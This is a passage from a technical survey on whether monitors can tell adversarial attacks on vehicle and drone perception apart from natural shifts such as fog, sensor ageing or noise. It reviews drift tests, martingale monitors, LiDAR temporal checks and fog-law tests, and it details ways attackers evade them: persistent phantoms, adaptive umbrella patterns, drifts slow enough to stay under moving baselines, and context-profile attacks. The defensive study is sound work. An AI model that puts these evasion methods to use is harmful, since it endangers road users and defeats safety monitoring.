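| 2% | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.111 |
| 1% | 0.044 | 0.089 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.067 |

With 10% of the images attacked, larger windows help a great deal. With 1%, the alarm rate stays near the 5% that chance alone produces. (The 1% entry for a window of 50 contains no attacked images, because half an image rounds down to none.)

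Part of the problem is the small reference set. The precision of the test depends on the effective sample size, *nm*/(*n* + *m*), where *n* is the number of reference images and *m* the number in the window. With 100 reference images, increasing the window from 50 to 1,000 raises the effective size from 33 to only 91, and no window can raise it above 100. The effective size needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the share of images attacked, so it increases a hundredfold when that share falls from 10% to 1%. By that rule, matching the first cell's 65% detection rate at a 1% share would take an effective size of about 3,300, or roughly 6,700 images each in the reference set and the window.

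Dilution can also make an alarm slight evidence against an attack. One attacked image in a window of 50 raised an alarm 5.0% of the time, whereas a window of harmless CIFAR-10.1 photographs set off VD 9.75% of the time. These rates suggest a likelihood ratio of about a half for such an attack over harmless shift, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different attack strengths and the first combined both statistics. This can happen because fog or a new camera affects every input, while an attacker may need to alter only one.

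Operators can partly overcome this by examining individual images in the window. Both statistics can be split into a contribution from each image, and the researchers suggest examining the largest contributors first. If a few images account for the alarm, a change affecting the whole camera is a less likely explanation. The 5% guarantee applies only to the window as a whole, so it doesn't cover this ranking.

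### Testing for "close enough"

With enough data, a two-sample test can detect differences too small to matter. A camera's images never follow exactly the same distribution two days running, so a monitor with large samples may raise an alarm almost constantly. In *closeness testing*, the operator chooses a tolerance ε, and the test raises an alarm only if the evidence shows that the distance between the distributions is greater than ε.

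The permutation threshold no longer works for closeness testing. Shuffling estimates how much two samples differ when they come from the same distribution, but closeness testing allows the two distributions to differ. The threshold would therefore be too low, and the test would flag differences the operator has agreed to accept.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, therefore calculate the threshold from a formula. They also modify MMD, because they found that two pairs of distributions can have the same MMD even though one pair is easier to tell apart. With the kernel used above, their distance is

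squared MMD / (4 − similarity within the first set − similarity within the second set).

In the earlier example, where the similarities within the sets were 0.8 and 0.7, this gives 0.3/2.5 = 0.12. A more scattered pair, with similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 within the sets and 0.1 between them, has the same squared MMD of 0.3, but its new distance is 0.3/3.5, or about 0.086. The tightly clustered pair gets the larger distance, which is consistent with it being easier to tell apart.

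For large samples of equal size *m*, the estimated distance is approximately normally distributed around the true distance, with standard deviation σ/√*m*, where σ is estimated from the data. A threshold of ε + 1.645σ/√*m* keeps false alarms to 5% when the true distance is exactly ε. If ε is 0.07, σ is 0.2 and each set has 100 images, the threshold is about 0.10, so the first pair would raise an alarm and the second would not.

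To set the tolerance, Zhou, Peng and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between a known pair of datasets and testing whether a new pair is further apart. A car maker could use recordings from dry days and days of light rain as the known pair, provided its perception model works well on both. This would formalise the higher threshold in the CIFAR-10.1 experiment, and *USAD* names closeness testing as a next step for its own statistics.

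The test gives only limited help in identifying the cause of drift. It separates familiar amounts of change from unfamiliar ones, so a weak attack can fall within the tolerance while a dust storm exceeds it. Its formula also assumes that samples are independent, which video frames are not.

### Separate monitors on inputs and outputs

The tests so far reduce a window to a single distance. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) try to identify the cause by running monitors at different points in the same system and noting which respond. Their main example is an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a controller steers accordingly.

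If the camera degrades, the images become grainier, but the aircraft should still follow the centreline about as well as before, so only the inputs change. At a new airport, the images look different and the runway has a different width, so both the inputs and the outputs change. A change in the inputs alone suggests replacing the sensor, while a change in both suggests collecting new data and retraining.

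Each monitor works like a betting game. A small neural network tries to tell recent data from older data. If nothing has changed, it can only guess, and it will be right half the time. The monitor's score starts at 1, and after *n* guesses, *S* of them correct, it is

*M* = e^*S* / ((1 + e)/2)^*n*.

Each correct guess multiplies the score by e/((1 + e)/2), or about 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by about 0.54. These two factors average exactly 1, so if the monitor guesses at random, its expected score after each guess equals its current score. A quantity with this property is called a *martingale*. The monitor raises an alarm when its score reaches 100. Twelve correct guesses in a row bring it to about 95, and the thirteenth takes it to about 140. Mistakes delay the alarm, so a network that is right 80% of the time needs about 26 guesses.

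For a martingale that starts at 1 and can't go below zero, the probability of *ever* reaching 100 is at most 1/100. Unlike a permutation test's 5% false-alarm rate, this bound covers the whole period of operation, however long. With two monitors, the chance that either ever raises a false alarm is at most 2%.

Hindy and colleagues tested the method 100 times in a flight simulator. They added random noise to the images to imitate sensor degradation, and used scenes from an airport absent from the training data to imitate a new environment. The method raised an alarm after an average of 14.92 steps for sensor degradation and 21.73 for a new environment, while an older martingale method took 38.10 and 62.80. Both methods identified the correct shift every time and raised no false alarms.

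The experiment shows that a runtime monitor can identify a cause quickly when engineers know the possible causes and how each one affects the system. If that knowledge is incomplete or wrong, the diagnosis can be wrong too. For instance, noise severe enough to make the aircraft wander would also change the outputs, and the monitors would wrongly indicate a new environment.

None of these experiments included an attack. A printed pattern on the runway that pulled the aircraft to one side would probably change both inputs and outputs, as a new airport does. The recommended response would then be to retrain on the attacker's images. A tiny digital perturbation might instead shift the outputs without triggering the input monitor. Neither natural cause in the study produces that combination, so it may be worth testing as a sign of manipulation.

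### Detectors tested on natural corruptions

Most adversarial detectors examine one image at a time, and their designers usually test them on clean and attacked images. *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples*, by Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, describes an older detector that recognised 96% of attacked images and could often identify the type of attack. But it has no category for natural shift, so it must label a foggy photograph either as clean or as some kind of attack.

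Four papers from 2026 differ widely in how far they deal with this problem:

- Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, compare an image's neighbours in two spaces. One is a classifier's feature space. The other comes from rounding each pixel value to a nearby prime number according to a secret key, which absorbs some small changes and turns others into jumps.
- Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, make six mild changes to each image, such as a two-degree rotation or slight blurring, and measure how well the classifier's answer holds up.
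- *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) trains patch detectors on clean and patched images, then tests them with natural noise added to both.
- Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They compare the image with a fixed set of descriptions and look for unusual patterns in the scores.

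| Work | Natural shifts with reported results | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|
| *USAD* | CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Whether an attack can be told from the natural shift |
| Kaul and colleagues | Gaussian noise | Detection accuracy under noise |
| Kalita and Singh | All 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, at five severities | Whether the score picks out wrong answers |
| *The Unseen Adversaries* | Additive noise at severity 2 | Patch detection and patch success under noise |
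| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | None listed | Whether attacked images can be told from clean ones |

CIFAR-10-C is a version of CIFAR-10 with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions. Kaul and colleagues describe this range of corruptions but report a result only for Gaussian noise, where their detector's accuracy was 96.43%. From this they conclude that the detector does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks. One type of noise can't support such a broad claim, especially since the same paper includes Gaussian blur among its 13 attacks. The detector's accuracy was 85.7% on blur and more than 95% on each of the other twelve. Detecting blur more accurately would improve the paper's results, but it could also cause more false attack alarms in a car when the lens fogs up.

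Kalita and Singh cover far more corruptions but never compare corrupted images with attacked ones. On the natural corruptions, they measured how well their consistency score separated the classifier's wrong answers from its right ones. For attacks, they report the AUROC, which here is the probability that the score ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 is chance). Against PGD, it fell from 0.83 to 0.80 to 0.73 as the permitted change per pixel rose from 2 to 4 to 8 levels.

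Their results still suggest that instability alone is a weak clue to the cause. Under natural noise, answers that changed when the image was slightly blurred were often wrong, so noise can produce the same kind of fragile answer as an attack. The consistency score was 0.05 to 0.11 better at finding errors under noise than the margin between the classifier's top two answers. But when Kalita and Singh trained a combined detector on the other types of corruption and tested it on noise, adding the consistency measures improved it by only 0.002. A detector tuned on known kinds of weather may therefore gain little from these measures in a new kind.

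Confidence might help to separate attacks from natural shift. At 8 levels, PGD produced wrong answers with such high confidence that an attacked image scored above a clean one about 98% of the time. An answer with unusually high confidence that is also easily changed could therefore point to an attack. But noise also makes classifiers overconfident, with average confidence 0.38 above accuracy in these experiments, so the combination would need testing on corrupted and attacked images side by side.

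Natural shift and attacks can also occur together. *The Unseen Adversaries* reports that adversarial patches alone fooled GoogLeNet, an image classifier, 10.93% of the time, but about 31% of the time when combined with additive noise. For a second classifier, Swin-Tiny, the rate rose from 0.67% to between 8.68% and 10.75%. A monitor that correctly attributes the noise to a poor sensor could still miss the patch, even though the noise makes the patch more likely to work.

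## Does timing give attacks away?

Most of the tests above ignore the order of the data. If a monitor shuffled a camera's last 50 images, their MMD from the reference set would stay the same. Yet the order often helps identify the cause, since dirt builds up on a lens over weeks, whereas covering the lens changes the image from one frame to the next. Timing exposes crude attacks, in some experiments nearly all of them. It is much less effective against an attacker who can hold an effect steady or introduce it slowly, and every timing rule also flags some harmless changes.

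### Onset and persistence

The simplest rule limits how fast a reading may change. Higgins, Jha and Wallom (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection for Sensor Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated three sensors measuring the distance to an object about 10 metres away. A fake echo cut the reading to 0.1 metres in one step and a deflected echo raised it to 100 metres, and both jumps stood out from the noise. But a leaf landing on the sensor, the paper's example of an event that shouldn't trigger the brakes, would also cause a jump. Low sun can blind a camera as the car rounds a bend, and a stone can crack a lens. A sudden onset therefore rules out slow causes such as corrosion, but not accidents like these.

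How long a change lasts also helps a little to identify its cause. A tunnel blocks satellite signals only until the car comes out, while a cracked lens affects the camera until it is replaced. Many attacks are intermittent, but a loose cable can also cause flickering. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lists flickering as one of five signs of sensor spoofing, because an attack often works only at certain distances and angles, so its effect comes and goes as the car moves.

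Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, judge anomalies by how long they last. A car's tracker, the software that links detections from frame to frame, keeps an object in memory for a set number of frames after the detector loses it. An attack shorter than that should do little harm, so their monitor raises an alarm only when an anomaly lasts longer.

Some newer trackers undermine that reasoning because they carry a learned internal state from each frame to the next. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* reports that a single attacked frame can corrupt this state, and that cleaning up the image afterwards doesn't reliably restore tracking. A monitor that waits for an anomaly to persist across frames would miss such an attack.

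### Rhythm and harmful moments

Many natural shifts follow the clock or the calendar. Images darken every evening, and a town uses water differently at weekends. A change that does not fit these patterns deserves a closer look, though a public holiday on a Wednesday will also cause such a change.

Attackers may time a change to coincide with danger. The 2025 review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues traces what each attack on a vehicle needs in order to cause a crash. Hiding an object from lidar, for example, leads to a collision when the attacker sustains the effect at close range and the target is moving. If such moments make up 2% of driving time, a random fault will fall in one of them 2% of the time, whereas an attack might do so 50% of the time. A change at such a moment would then have a likelihood ratio of 25 in favor of an attack, which is strong evidence.

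Natural faults are also more likely at some dangerous moments. Low sun dazzles cameras during the evening rush hour, and heavy rain blurs lenses while making the road slippery. Engineers focus on failures that hurt someone, so the cases they study will tend to coincide with danger whatever the cause. To use timing as evidence of an attack, an operator would need a record of harmless faults too.

### Could the object have moved there?

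Physics gives a firmer rule, since a real car can't materialise eight metres ahead. A *temporal consistency check* applies it in three steps:

1. **Predict.** Use earlier frames to estimate where each object should be now.
2. **Align.** Put the prediction and the current detections on the same map.
3. **Compare.** Flag any detected object that could not have moved there.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents a temporal consistency check called 3D-TC2. It divides an overhead view of the scene into a grid, and a neural network uses 20 earlier lidar frames to predict what each cell should contain. 3D-TC2 then lays the detector's boxes over the grid. If the detector reports a car where the network predicted only background, such as road, in most cells, 3D-TC2 flags the car as a possible fake.

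You et al. inserted a fake car about eight metres ahead of the vehicle in each of 362 frames. One detector accepted 353 of the fakes as cars, and 3D-TC2 flagged 348 of those, or 98.6%. With a second detector, it flagged 98.3%. Recall, which in this paper covers genuine objects as well as fakes, was over 91% with both. 3D-TC2 flagged only 57% and 47% of fake pedestrians with the two detectors. The researchers attribute this to the prediction network, which classifies only about 77% of pedestrians correctly.

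*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) works with raw laser points instead of boxes. It moves the points from ten earlier frames to where they should be now, merges them with the current frame and groups neighbouring points into clusters. It treats a cluster made up entirely of new points as suspect. On the attack data from the 3D-TC2 study, ADoPT caught 95–98% of the fakes, depending on the type of object, and raised false alarms on 4.5% of unattacked frames. On fake cars made of fewer points, it caught 85% with 9.3% false alarms. Cho and colleagues measured 3D-TC2's false alarm rate at 16–21%.

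These rates are still high for a moving car. With a lidar producing ten frames a second, a 4.5% rate would mean about 27 false alarms a minute. ADoPT also took 2.1 seconds to reach a decision, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 58 metres. A faster setting took 0.7 seconds and kept roughly 87% of the accuracy.

Some false alarms are hard to avoid because real objects can also appear suddenly, as when a child steps out from between parked cars. Because the check will sometimes be wrong, You et al. recommend that the car put avoiding a collision first.

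### Phantoms that stay in view

Both experiments inserted each fake into a single frame, but spoofing equipment can now sustain a fake for several seconds. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated phantom cars that last 32 frames, or about 3.2 seconds. In one version, the phantom stays at a fixed place in the world, so it gets closer as a parked car would. After the first second, all ten earlier frames that ADoPT uses would contain the phantom, so its presence would look normal.

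Cho and colleagues suggest that ADoPT could cope by deleting fake points as soon as it finds them, so that it always compares new frames with a clean history. They didn't test this. If the first alarm were false, the system would delete a real pedestrian from the history, and the pedestrian would then look new again in the next frame.

A detector that takes in several frames doesn't necessarily check them against each other. Zhang, Panse and colleagues compared single-frame and four-frame versions of the detector CenterPoint. In the hardest setting with fixed phantoms, the attack fooled the single-frame version 32% of the time and the four-frame version 45% of the time. Extra frames did help against attacks that hide real cars, reducing the success rate of the widest attack tested from 77% to 59%.

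The researchers found that detectors with memory still rely mainly on the current frame. They suspect that a common training method, pasting recorded objects into other scenes, teaches detectors to accept objects that appear suddenly.

The same limit applies to cameras. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested attacks on a pedestrian detector that combines information over time. The detector filtered out attacks whose effect varied from frame to frame, but a pattern with a consistent effect got through.

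A longer record can still help when the attacker is one of several participants. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) studies cars that share what their sensors detect, with one car sending subtly false data. Defences that checked only whether the cars agreed at a given moment did poorly. A defence that also checked motion over time and kept a trust record for each car recovered much more of the lost accuracy.

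### Real objects that mislead

A physical object passes a motion check because it moves continuously and appears in a plausible place in every frame. If an attack changes what the system takes the object to be, or how large it appears, checking whether the object could have moved there won't detect the attack.

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, which compares an object's label with its movement. If the detector labels an object "person" but the object's box moves and changes size like a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. The researchers report that it caught 99% of adaptive attacks with 5% false alarms. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system of the same name that validates an object by checking its parts, such as a person's limbs. The researchers report that an adaptive attack on VOGUES needs perturbations 30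 times stronger than those used in earlier attacks on tracking.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested both defences with an umbrella. The target was a drone that follows a person by keeping the box around that person the same size in the picture. A pattern printed on the umbrella makes the tracker shrink the box to a small part of the umbrella. The drone's controller responds as if the person had moved away, and flies the drone closer.

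In the adaptive version, the attackers also designed the pattern so that the shrunken box would move as a pedestrian's box normally does. The table shows how often each defence raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers:

| What the drone was following | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Attack umbrella, ordinary version | 60.7% | 88.8% |
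| Attack umbrella, adaptive version | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard raised an alarm on 2.8% of the adaptive attacks on drone videos. An alarm on those videos was four times as likely under the adaptive attack as without one, but that difference is of little use when the monitor misses 97% of the attacks. The 2.8% is also below the 5% false alarm rate reported for PercepGuard on harmless driving data, though that rate comes from a different kind of video.

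The VOGUES results are worse for attribution. An alarm was 14 times as likely under the adaptive attack as during normal tracking, but an ordinary umbrella set off even more alarms. The likelihood ratio of attack to umbrella is about 0.8, so an alarm is slight evidence for the umbrella. On one of the four trackers, though, the attack set off slightly more alarms than the umbrella.

Evading the checks weakened the attack only slightly. Against one tracker, its success score fell from 78.7% to 76.8% when the attackers adapted it to PercepGuard. But they had full knowledge of the tracker, and they tested the adaptive patterns on recorded video, not in flight. A different umbrella, without the adaptation, pulled a commercial DJI drone to within net-gun range in six of ten flights.

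The 2.8% doesn't directly contradict Man and colleagues' 99%. Xie and colleagues tested the published model, which takes only the last ten boxes, whereas Man and colleagues' full design also uses context such as the vehicle's own speed. A drone that also used its own speed might detect that it had flown several metres towards a person without the person's box growing.

Some attacks don't need a printed pattern. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) describes two manoeuvres that an ordinary walker or driver can perform to make a tracker confuse one object with another. The movement is real, so a monitor can't reject it as physically impossible.

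### Slow change and moving baselines

A gradual attack avoids the sudden jump. Xu and colleagues simulated a fairly quick one, which added 0.2 to a car's sideways coordinate in each of ten frames. PhyScout detected it by comparing where landmarks should have appeared in the camera image with where they did appear. The mismatch rose to 132, above the alarm threshold of 40. The comparison worked because the attacker had not tampered with the camera.

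An attacker with months to spare is harder to catch. Suppose a distance sensor should read the same value each morning against a fixed wall, and the monitor raises an alarm when the reading is more than 20 cm from its baseline. The baseline can be the value measured at installation, or the average of the previous 30 days. The table shows the first alarm for three steady drifts:

| Drift per day | Fixed baseline | 30-day moving baseline |
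|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cm, ordinary ageing | Day 201 | Never |
| 1 cm, patient attacker | Day 21 | Never |
| 2 cm, impatient attacker | Day 11 | Day 13 |

The moving baseline follows the drift. At 1 cm a day, the average of the previous 30 days lags behind today's reading by 15.5 cm, so the gap never reaches the 20 cm threshold. After 100 days, the sensor is wrong by a metre and the monitor has raised no alarm. An attacker who shifts the reading by less than about 1.3 cm a day can continue indefinitely without being detected by this monitor.

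The fixed baseline detects the patient attacker, but it eventually flags ordinary ageing too. Speed distinguishes the two in this case, because the attacker's drift of 1 cm a day is ten times faster than the sensor's ageing. An attacker who slows to 0.1 cm a day removes that difference and triggers the alarm on the same day ageing would.

Adding up small deviations over time makes the monitor more sensitive, but it must still allow for normal variation. If it ignores gaps of up to 5 cm from the moving baseline, the attacker can stay hidden by drifting at less than about a third of a centimetre a day. A more useful safeguard is to keep both a moving and a fixed baseline. The moving one catches sudden changes, and the fixed one limits how far the sensor may drift in total before somebody inspects it.

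### Drifts that common detectors miss

Slow drift is not the only change that can escape a comparison between two windows. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, prove which changes remain invisible even with unlimited data and a perfect measure of distance. The answer depends on how the detector chooses its windows:

- **Two adjacent sliding windows of equal length** miss any pattern that repeats with the length of the window.
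- **A fixed reference window** misses a pattern that repeats with the length of the current window, provided its average matches the reference.
- **A reference window that keeps growing** misses only changes that end before the initial reference period does.

Suppose someone steals water from a pipe between two and three every morning. Every 24-hour window contains exactly one hour of theft, so a detector that compares each day with the one before finds no difference after the first day of theft. It could detect the change on that first day, unless the theft began before monitoring did. But the change affects only one hour in 24, and the *USAD* experiments with diluted attacks suggest that the detector would often miss it.

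Hinder and colleagues checked the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 data points, using windows of 100. They ran each test 500 times and recorded the smallest p-value in each stream; a value near zero means the test found drift. The theory predicts that sliding windows will miss a certain repeating pattern. On that pattern, their smallest p-value was between 0.27 and 0.39 in 80% of runs, well above any usual alarm threshold. With a growing reference window, it was practically zero. The other results also matched the theory, with one exception.

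The blind spot can help a detector ignore normal cycles. In measurements from a water network, a detector with one-day windows mostly flagged weekends, whereas one with one-week windows mainly flagged a leak. But one-week windows can also hide a theft that follows the weekly cycle. Combining detectors helps because a change must then escape all of them, but a daily theft also repeats every week, so it escapes both one-day and one-week windows. Windows of six and a half days would not share that blind spot, but they would also respond to the ordinary difference between day and night.

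## Does the spatial pattern give attacks away?

An attack that passes every timing check still has to change some part of the image, and the shape of that change may help reveal it. Checking whether the change has the structure that a particular natural cause would produce is more informative than checking how much of the image changed. There are too many exceptions to the common intuition that nature affects the whole image, as fog does, while an attacker alters a small part of it, as with a sticker on a road sign.

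### Global and local changes

| | Whole image | Part of the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural** | Fog, darkness, blur from a rough road | A raindrop, mud or an insect on the lens; glare |
| **Deliberate** | Universal noise, motion blur induced with sound | A printed patch, a sticker on the lens |

Local damage from natural causes is common. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists mud, dirt and insects that create blind spots, and dust on the image sensor that leaves dark spots.

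Attacks can also cover the whole image. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines a *universal perturbation* as a noise pattern that is likely to change a model's answer on any image the attacker adds it to. The acoustic blur that Zhou and colleagues simulated also affects the whole image.

Some deliberate local changes look like dirt. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists an earlier attack that used a translucent sticker on the camera lens. In physical tests, the sticker made a detector miss 42.3% of stop signs.

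Movement within the image can show whether the cause is on the lens or in the scene. A mark on the lens stays at the same pixels while the car drives, whereas a patch on a road sign moves and grows with the sign. But mud and a sticker on the lens both stay at the same pixels, so movement doesn't show whether the cause is natural or deliberate.

### The fog law

Fog has a more distinctive structure because it hides distant objects more than near ones. If it is equally dense everywhere, the share of an object's light that survives a distance *d* is

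*t* = exp(−β*d*),

where β measures the fog's density. Fog also scatters daylight towards the camera, so the camera receives

object's brightness × *t* + fog's brightness × (1 − *t*).

The table assumes a dark car of brightness 50 in fog of brightness 200, with β = 0.03 per metre, the value *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) uses for light fog. It compares the fog with an even veil that lets through 55% of the light at every distance, as a film over the lens might.

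| Distance to the car | Light surviving the fog | Car's brightness in fog | Car's brightness behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 55% | 118 | 118 |
| 50 m | 22% | 167 | 118 |
| 100 m | 5% | 193 | 118 |

At 20 metres, the car looks the same in the fog as it does behind the veil. At 100 metres, the fog almost hides the car, but the veil is equally strong at all depths and leaves it as clear as it was at 20. A monitor can therefore distinguish the veil from real fog by calculating −ln(*t*)/*d* at each distance. Real fog gives 0.03 every time, while the veil gives 0.03 at 20 metres and 0.006 at 100.

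An image that fails the test could still be natural, because condensation on the lens also veils near and far objects equally. Failing does rule out fog as the whole explanation, which is most useful when the operator was about to accept that explanation. Passing doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker can simulate fog by applying the same law to a depth map.

### The depth information the test needs

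A single photograph rarely contains enough information for this test, because a pale object nearby can look like a dark one in fog. In *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025) estimate β by tracking objects as a car approaches them, using two side-by-side cameras to measure the distances. The method needs at least 15 landmarks, each seen in four or more frames, and updates its estimate only after the car has moved at least five metres.

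On three sets of synthetic images, the typical error in β was between 9% and 21%. An even veil changes the apparent β fivefold between 20 and 100 metres, so it should be detectable despite errors of that size. But the synthetic fog followed the law exactly, and nobody knows the true β of the real fog that Ding and colleagues recorded. They designed the method to help cars see through fog and did not test it on attacks.

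Estimating β also requires accurate brightness and distance measurements. Cameras usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale, which biases β unless engineers calibrate for it. The distance must be measured from the camera to the object, but *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) notes that datasets commonly give the distance from the image plane. For an object 45 degrees to one side, the true distance is 41% greater. The method also relies on tracking, which worked poorly in countryside with few distinct features and in traffic moving at the car's own speed.

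*Object Detection in Foggy Scenes by Embedding Depth and Reconstruction* (2022) compares −ln(*t*) with the depth map without requiring β. It rescales both to a common range and measures how much they differ across the image. The paper uses this difference to train an object detector, but a monitor could use it to check whether haze follows the scene's depth.

Uneven fog can make either test fail. Suppose a fog bank with β = 0.03 begins 50 metres ahead. An object at 20 metres is clear, so its apparent β is zero, while one at 100 metres keeps 22% of its light, which gives an apparent β of 0.015. The monitor would wrongly reject real fog because the two values differ. Ding and colleagues reduce the problem by assuming that the fog is even only within the small area the car is currently mapping, and their estimates followed real fog as its density changed along a road. A sharp edge inside that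 area would still break the assumption. Rain and snow are too uneven for the model, and the usual assumption that the fog has one brightness generally holds only by day.

Simulated fog can fail as well. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) creates fog by blending a smooth random pattern into the image, without accounting for distance. A monitor that applied the fog law correctly would reject many of these images, and a researcher who had labelled them "natural" would count each rejection as a false alarm. Ding and colleagues' recordings would make a better test because they include clear footage of the same routes. Researchers could add an even veil to that footage and compare it with the real fog.

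### Frequency content

Many detectors look for unusual fine detail instead. A *Fourier transform* describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies are fine detail. *FeatureLens* (2025) divides these frequencies into low, middle and high bands and calculates each band's share of the total energy. It also measures how evenly the energy is spread, since adversarial perturbations tend to add high-frequency energy.

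Sensor noise also adds high-frequency energy. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) found that noise stands out at high frequencies because natural images have very little energy there. It also found that weather and contrast changes are concentrated at low frequencies. A monitor that treats extra high-frequency energy as an attack might therefore raise no alarm for fog but a false alarm for a noisy night-time image. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) points out that software that sharpens pictures also adds fine detail by design.

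A better test measures how much the model depends on the fine detail. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The detector smooths the image to weaken its middle and high frequencies, then measures how similar CLIP's internal descriptions of the original and the smoothed copy are. Low similarity suggests an attack.

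The test of this measure used 1,000 photographs and, unusually, included images with random noise among the harmless ones. Descriptions of clean and noisy images stayed stable even under heavy smoothing, whereas those of attacked images changed abruptly. This held even when the attack changed each pixel by at most 1 of 255 brightness levels and the random noise changed it by up to 4. The measure is therefore better evidence about the cause than the amount of high-frequency energy, at least for this kind of noise.

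Blur would be a harder case. A blurred image has little fine detail to remove, so smoothing should barely change its description, whether the blur came from a dirty lens or an acoustic attack.

Attackers can also switch to low frequencies. Nie and colleagues found this inefficient, since a low-frequency attack needed changes of 16 levels to do the damage a high-frequency one did with 2. Changes that large leave visible waves in the picture, but a driverless car may have nobody watching its camera feed. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) limited both kinds of attack to changes of 8 levels against a vision-language model and reported success rates of 79% for low-frequency attacks and 82% for high-frequency ones. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a method whose perturbations are mostly low-frequency. Smoothing would leave much of that perturbation in place, so Nie and colleagues'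 check might well miss it.

Frequency content also leaves out the structure that makes the fog law useful. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that training a classifier on noise with the same average frequency statistics as simulated fog made it worse at recognising images with the fog itself. Two changes can share these statistics and still affect a model very differently.

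### Agreement between overlapping regions

A model that labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on relies on each pixel's surroundings. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, use this to check whether the labels survive a change of surroundings:

1. Cut two overlapping squares from the image at random positions.
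2. Run the model on each square separately.
3. Compare the labels in the area the squares share.
4. Repeat with other pairs and average the agreement. If it is lower than on clean images, raise an alarm.

For each type of object, agreement is the number of pixels that both runs label as that type, divided by the number that at least one run labels that way. If one run labels 100 pixels "car", the other labels 80, and 60 pixels are in both sets, the agreement is 60/(100 + 80 − 60), or 0.5.

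The check separated clean from attacked images on two driving datasets with an AUROC close to 1. Xiao and colleagues report that it also worked against attackers who knew the method, because those attackers couldn't predict which squares it would choose. A simpler check, which blurred the image and looked for changed labels, failed against such attackers.

The attacks the check caught, though, tried to relabel the whole scene, for example in the shape of Hello Kitty. A small patch that fits inside both squares might produce the same wrong label in each, and the check would then miss it. Fog could cause a false alarm, because a model with low confidence about a distant object may label it differently in each square.

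Another option is to compare two models on the same image. In a road test for *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a car approached a printed stop sign designed to fool only its object detector. The detector failed at 25 and 20 metres, but a second model, which outlines objects, still recognised the sign, and the disagreement exposed the attack.

### Whether objects fit their surroundings

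A *context check* looks for objects that don't belong in the scene. If an attacker makes a stop sign look like a speed limit sign, the monitor may flag it because speed limit signs rarely stand at junctions. SCEME, a context check published in 2020, builds a list of numbers for each detected object, called its *context profile*, which describes how the object relates to other objects, the background and the whole scene. For each type of object, SCEME trains a small network to compress and rebuild normal profiles. The network badly distorts unusual profiles, and a large enough distortion raises an alarm.

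The check had performed well on existing attacks. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), several of whom had helped develop SCEME, then designed an attack to pass the check. They first altered the image until the object detector gave the wrong label, then searched for a context profile that SCEME would accept for that label, and finally altered the image again to produce that profile. In one odd case, the attack passed off a car as a television by making the detector label part of the car park as a table.

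The table shows how many of the attacks that fooled the detector also passed SCEME, on two standard sets of photographs. The threshold was set so that SCEME raised a false alarm on 10% of unaltered images.

| Attacker's aim | VOC, ordinary attack | VOC, adaptive attack | COCO, ordinary attack | COCO, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an object's label | 19.9% | 90.5% | 11.9% | 83.7% |
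| Hide an object | 30.1% | 87.2% | 11.2% | 75.5% |
| Create a false object | 43.6% | 96.4% | 19.4% | 86.1% |

On the VOC photographs, SCEME raised an alarm on 80% of ordinary label-changing attacks, eight times its false alarm rate on unaltered images. It raised an alarm on 9.5% of adaptive attacks, slightly below the false alarm rate, so an alarm was not evidence of an adaptive attack.

Trying to pass the check only reduced the share of label-changing attacks that fooled the detector from 97% to 89%. About 80% of all attempts both fooled the detector and passed the check. The attackers didn't need the defender's own models. When they trained their own copies on different photographs, 92% of the successful attacks still passed. Crowded scenes were harder to attack, probably because more objects have to fit together.

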